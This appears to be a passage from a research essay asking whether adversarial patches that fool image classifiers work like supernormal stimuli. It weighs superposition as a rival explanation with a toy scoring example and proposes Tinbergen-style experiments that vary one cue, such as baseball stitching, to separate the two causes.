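The analogy with supernormal stimuli fits less well when a patch shows no feature of its class. Flower patches made networks output "car" and "Barack Obama", and many other patches look like texture or noise. This doesn't rule out the analogy, because a banded knitting needle doesn't look much like a gull either, and a patch might exaggerate a cue that people overlook. But if every unrecognizable patch counted as an exaggeration of some unknown cue, no result could contradict the analogy. To support it, someone has to identify the cue and show that it affects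 how networks classify ordinary photographs.

Karmon and colleagues' gradient test doesn't settle the matter either, because a network's response to an exaggerated cue may already have levelled off.

There are also rival explanations for a strong response. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial vulnerability, or even the main one. They studied faint perturbations and not patches, but a simple example shows how the same mechanism could mimic exaggeration. Suppose a unit's score for "bird" is

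$$S = b + 0.1\,(u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_{20})$$

where $b$ is the strength of a beak and the $u_i$ are 20 unrelated features that interfere slightly. In photographs, $b$ is at most 1 and the unrelated features rarely occur together, so the score seldom exceeds 1.2. A picture with an enormous beak, $b = 2$, scores 2. A picture with no beak but all 20 unrelated features at strength 1 also scores 2. Both beat the photographs by the same amount, but only the first is a supernormal beak.

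### Separating exaggeration from other causes

Distinguishing these cases would require Tinbergen's method of varying one cue by hand. For a "baseball" patch that seems to contain red stitching, the experimenter would first paint out the stitching in photographs of real baseballs, to check that the network uses it there, and then make four more measurements.

| Measurement | If the patch exaggerates stitching | If something else drives it |
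| --- | --- | --- |
| Draw patches with thicker, redder and more numerous stitches, without using the optimizer | They beat the best baseball photographs and approach the patch | They do no better than the photographs |
| Paint out the stitching in the optimized patch | Most of the effect disappears | Most of the effect remains |
| Switch off units that respond to stitching in photographs | The patch loses most of its effect | The patch keeps most of its effect |
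| Compare activity in the middle layers | The patch acts like photographs of stitching, but more strongly | The patch is no more like them than other photographs are |

The baseball photographs in the first measurement should include the best from a large collection, pasted in at the same size. The second measurement needs a control that paints out an equally large area elsewhere in the patch, since any damage to an optimized pattern may weaken it.

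The last measurement adapts the layer-by-layer check by Geirhos and colleagues, who compared each visualization with photographs of its whole class. A patch that exaggerated only the stitching could score low on that comparison even if the analogy were right, because it would lack the ball's outline, the glove and the grass. Close-up photographs of stitching, pasted onto the same backgrounds as the patch, would be a fairer reference. Their rank correlation also isn't affected by the overall strength of activation, so the experimenter would have to measure separately whether the patch activates the same units more strongly than the photographs do.

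Mixed results are likely. For instance, painting out the stitching might remove 60% of a patch's effect, while patterns that nobody has identified cause the other 40%. The experimenter should therefore test patches for many classes, chosen without regard to their appearance, and report how much of each patch's effect the exaggerated cue explains.
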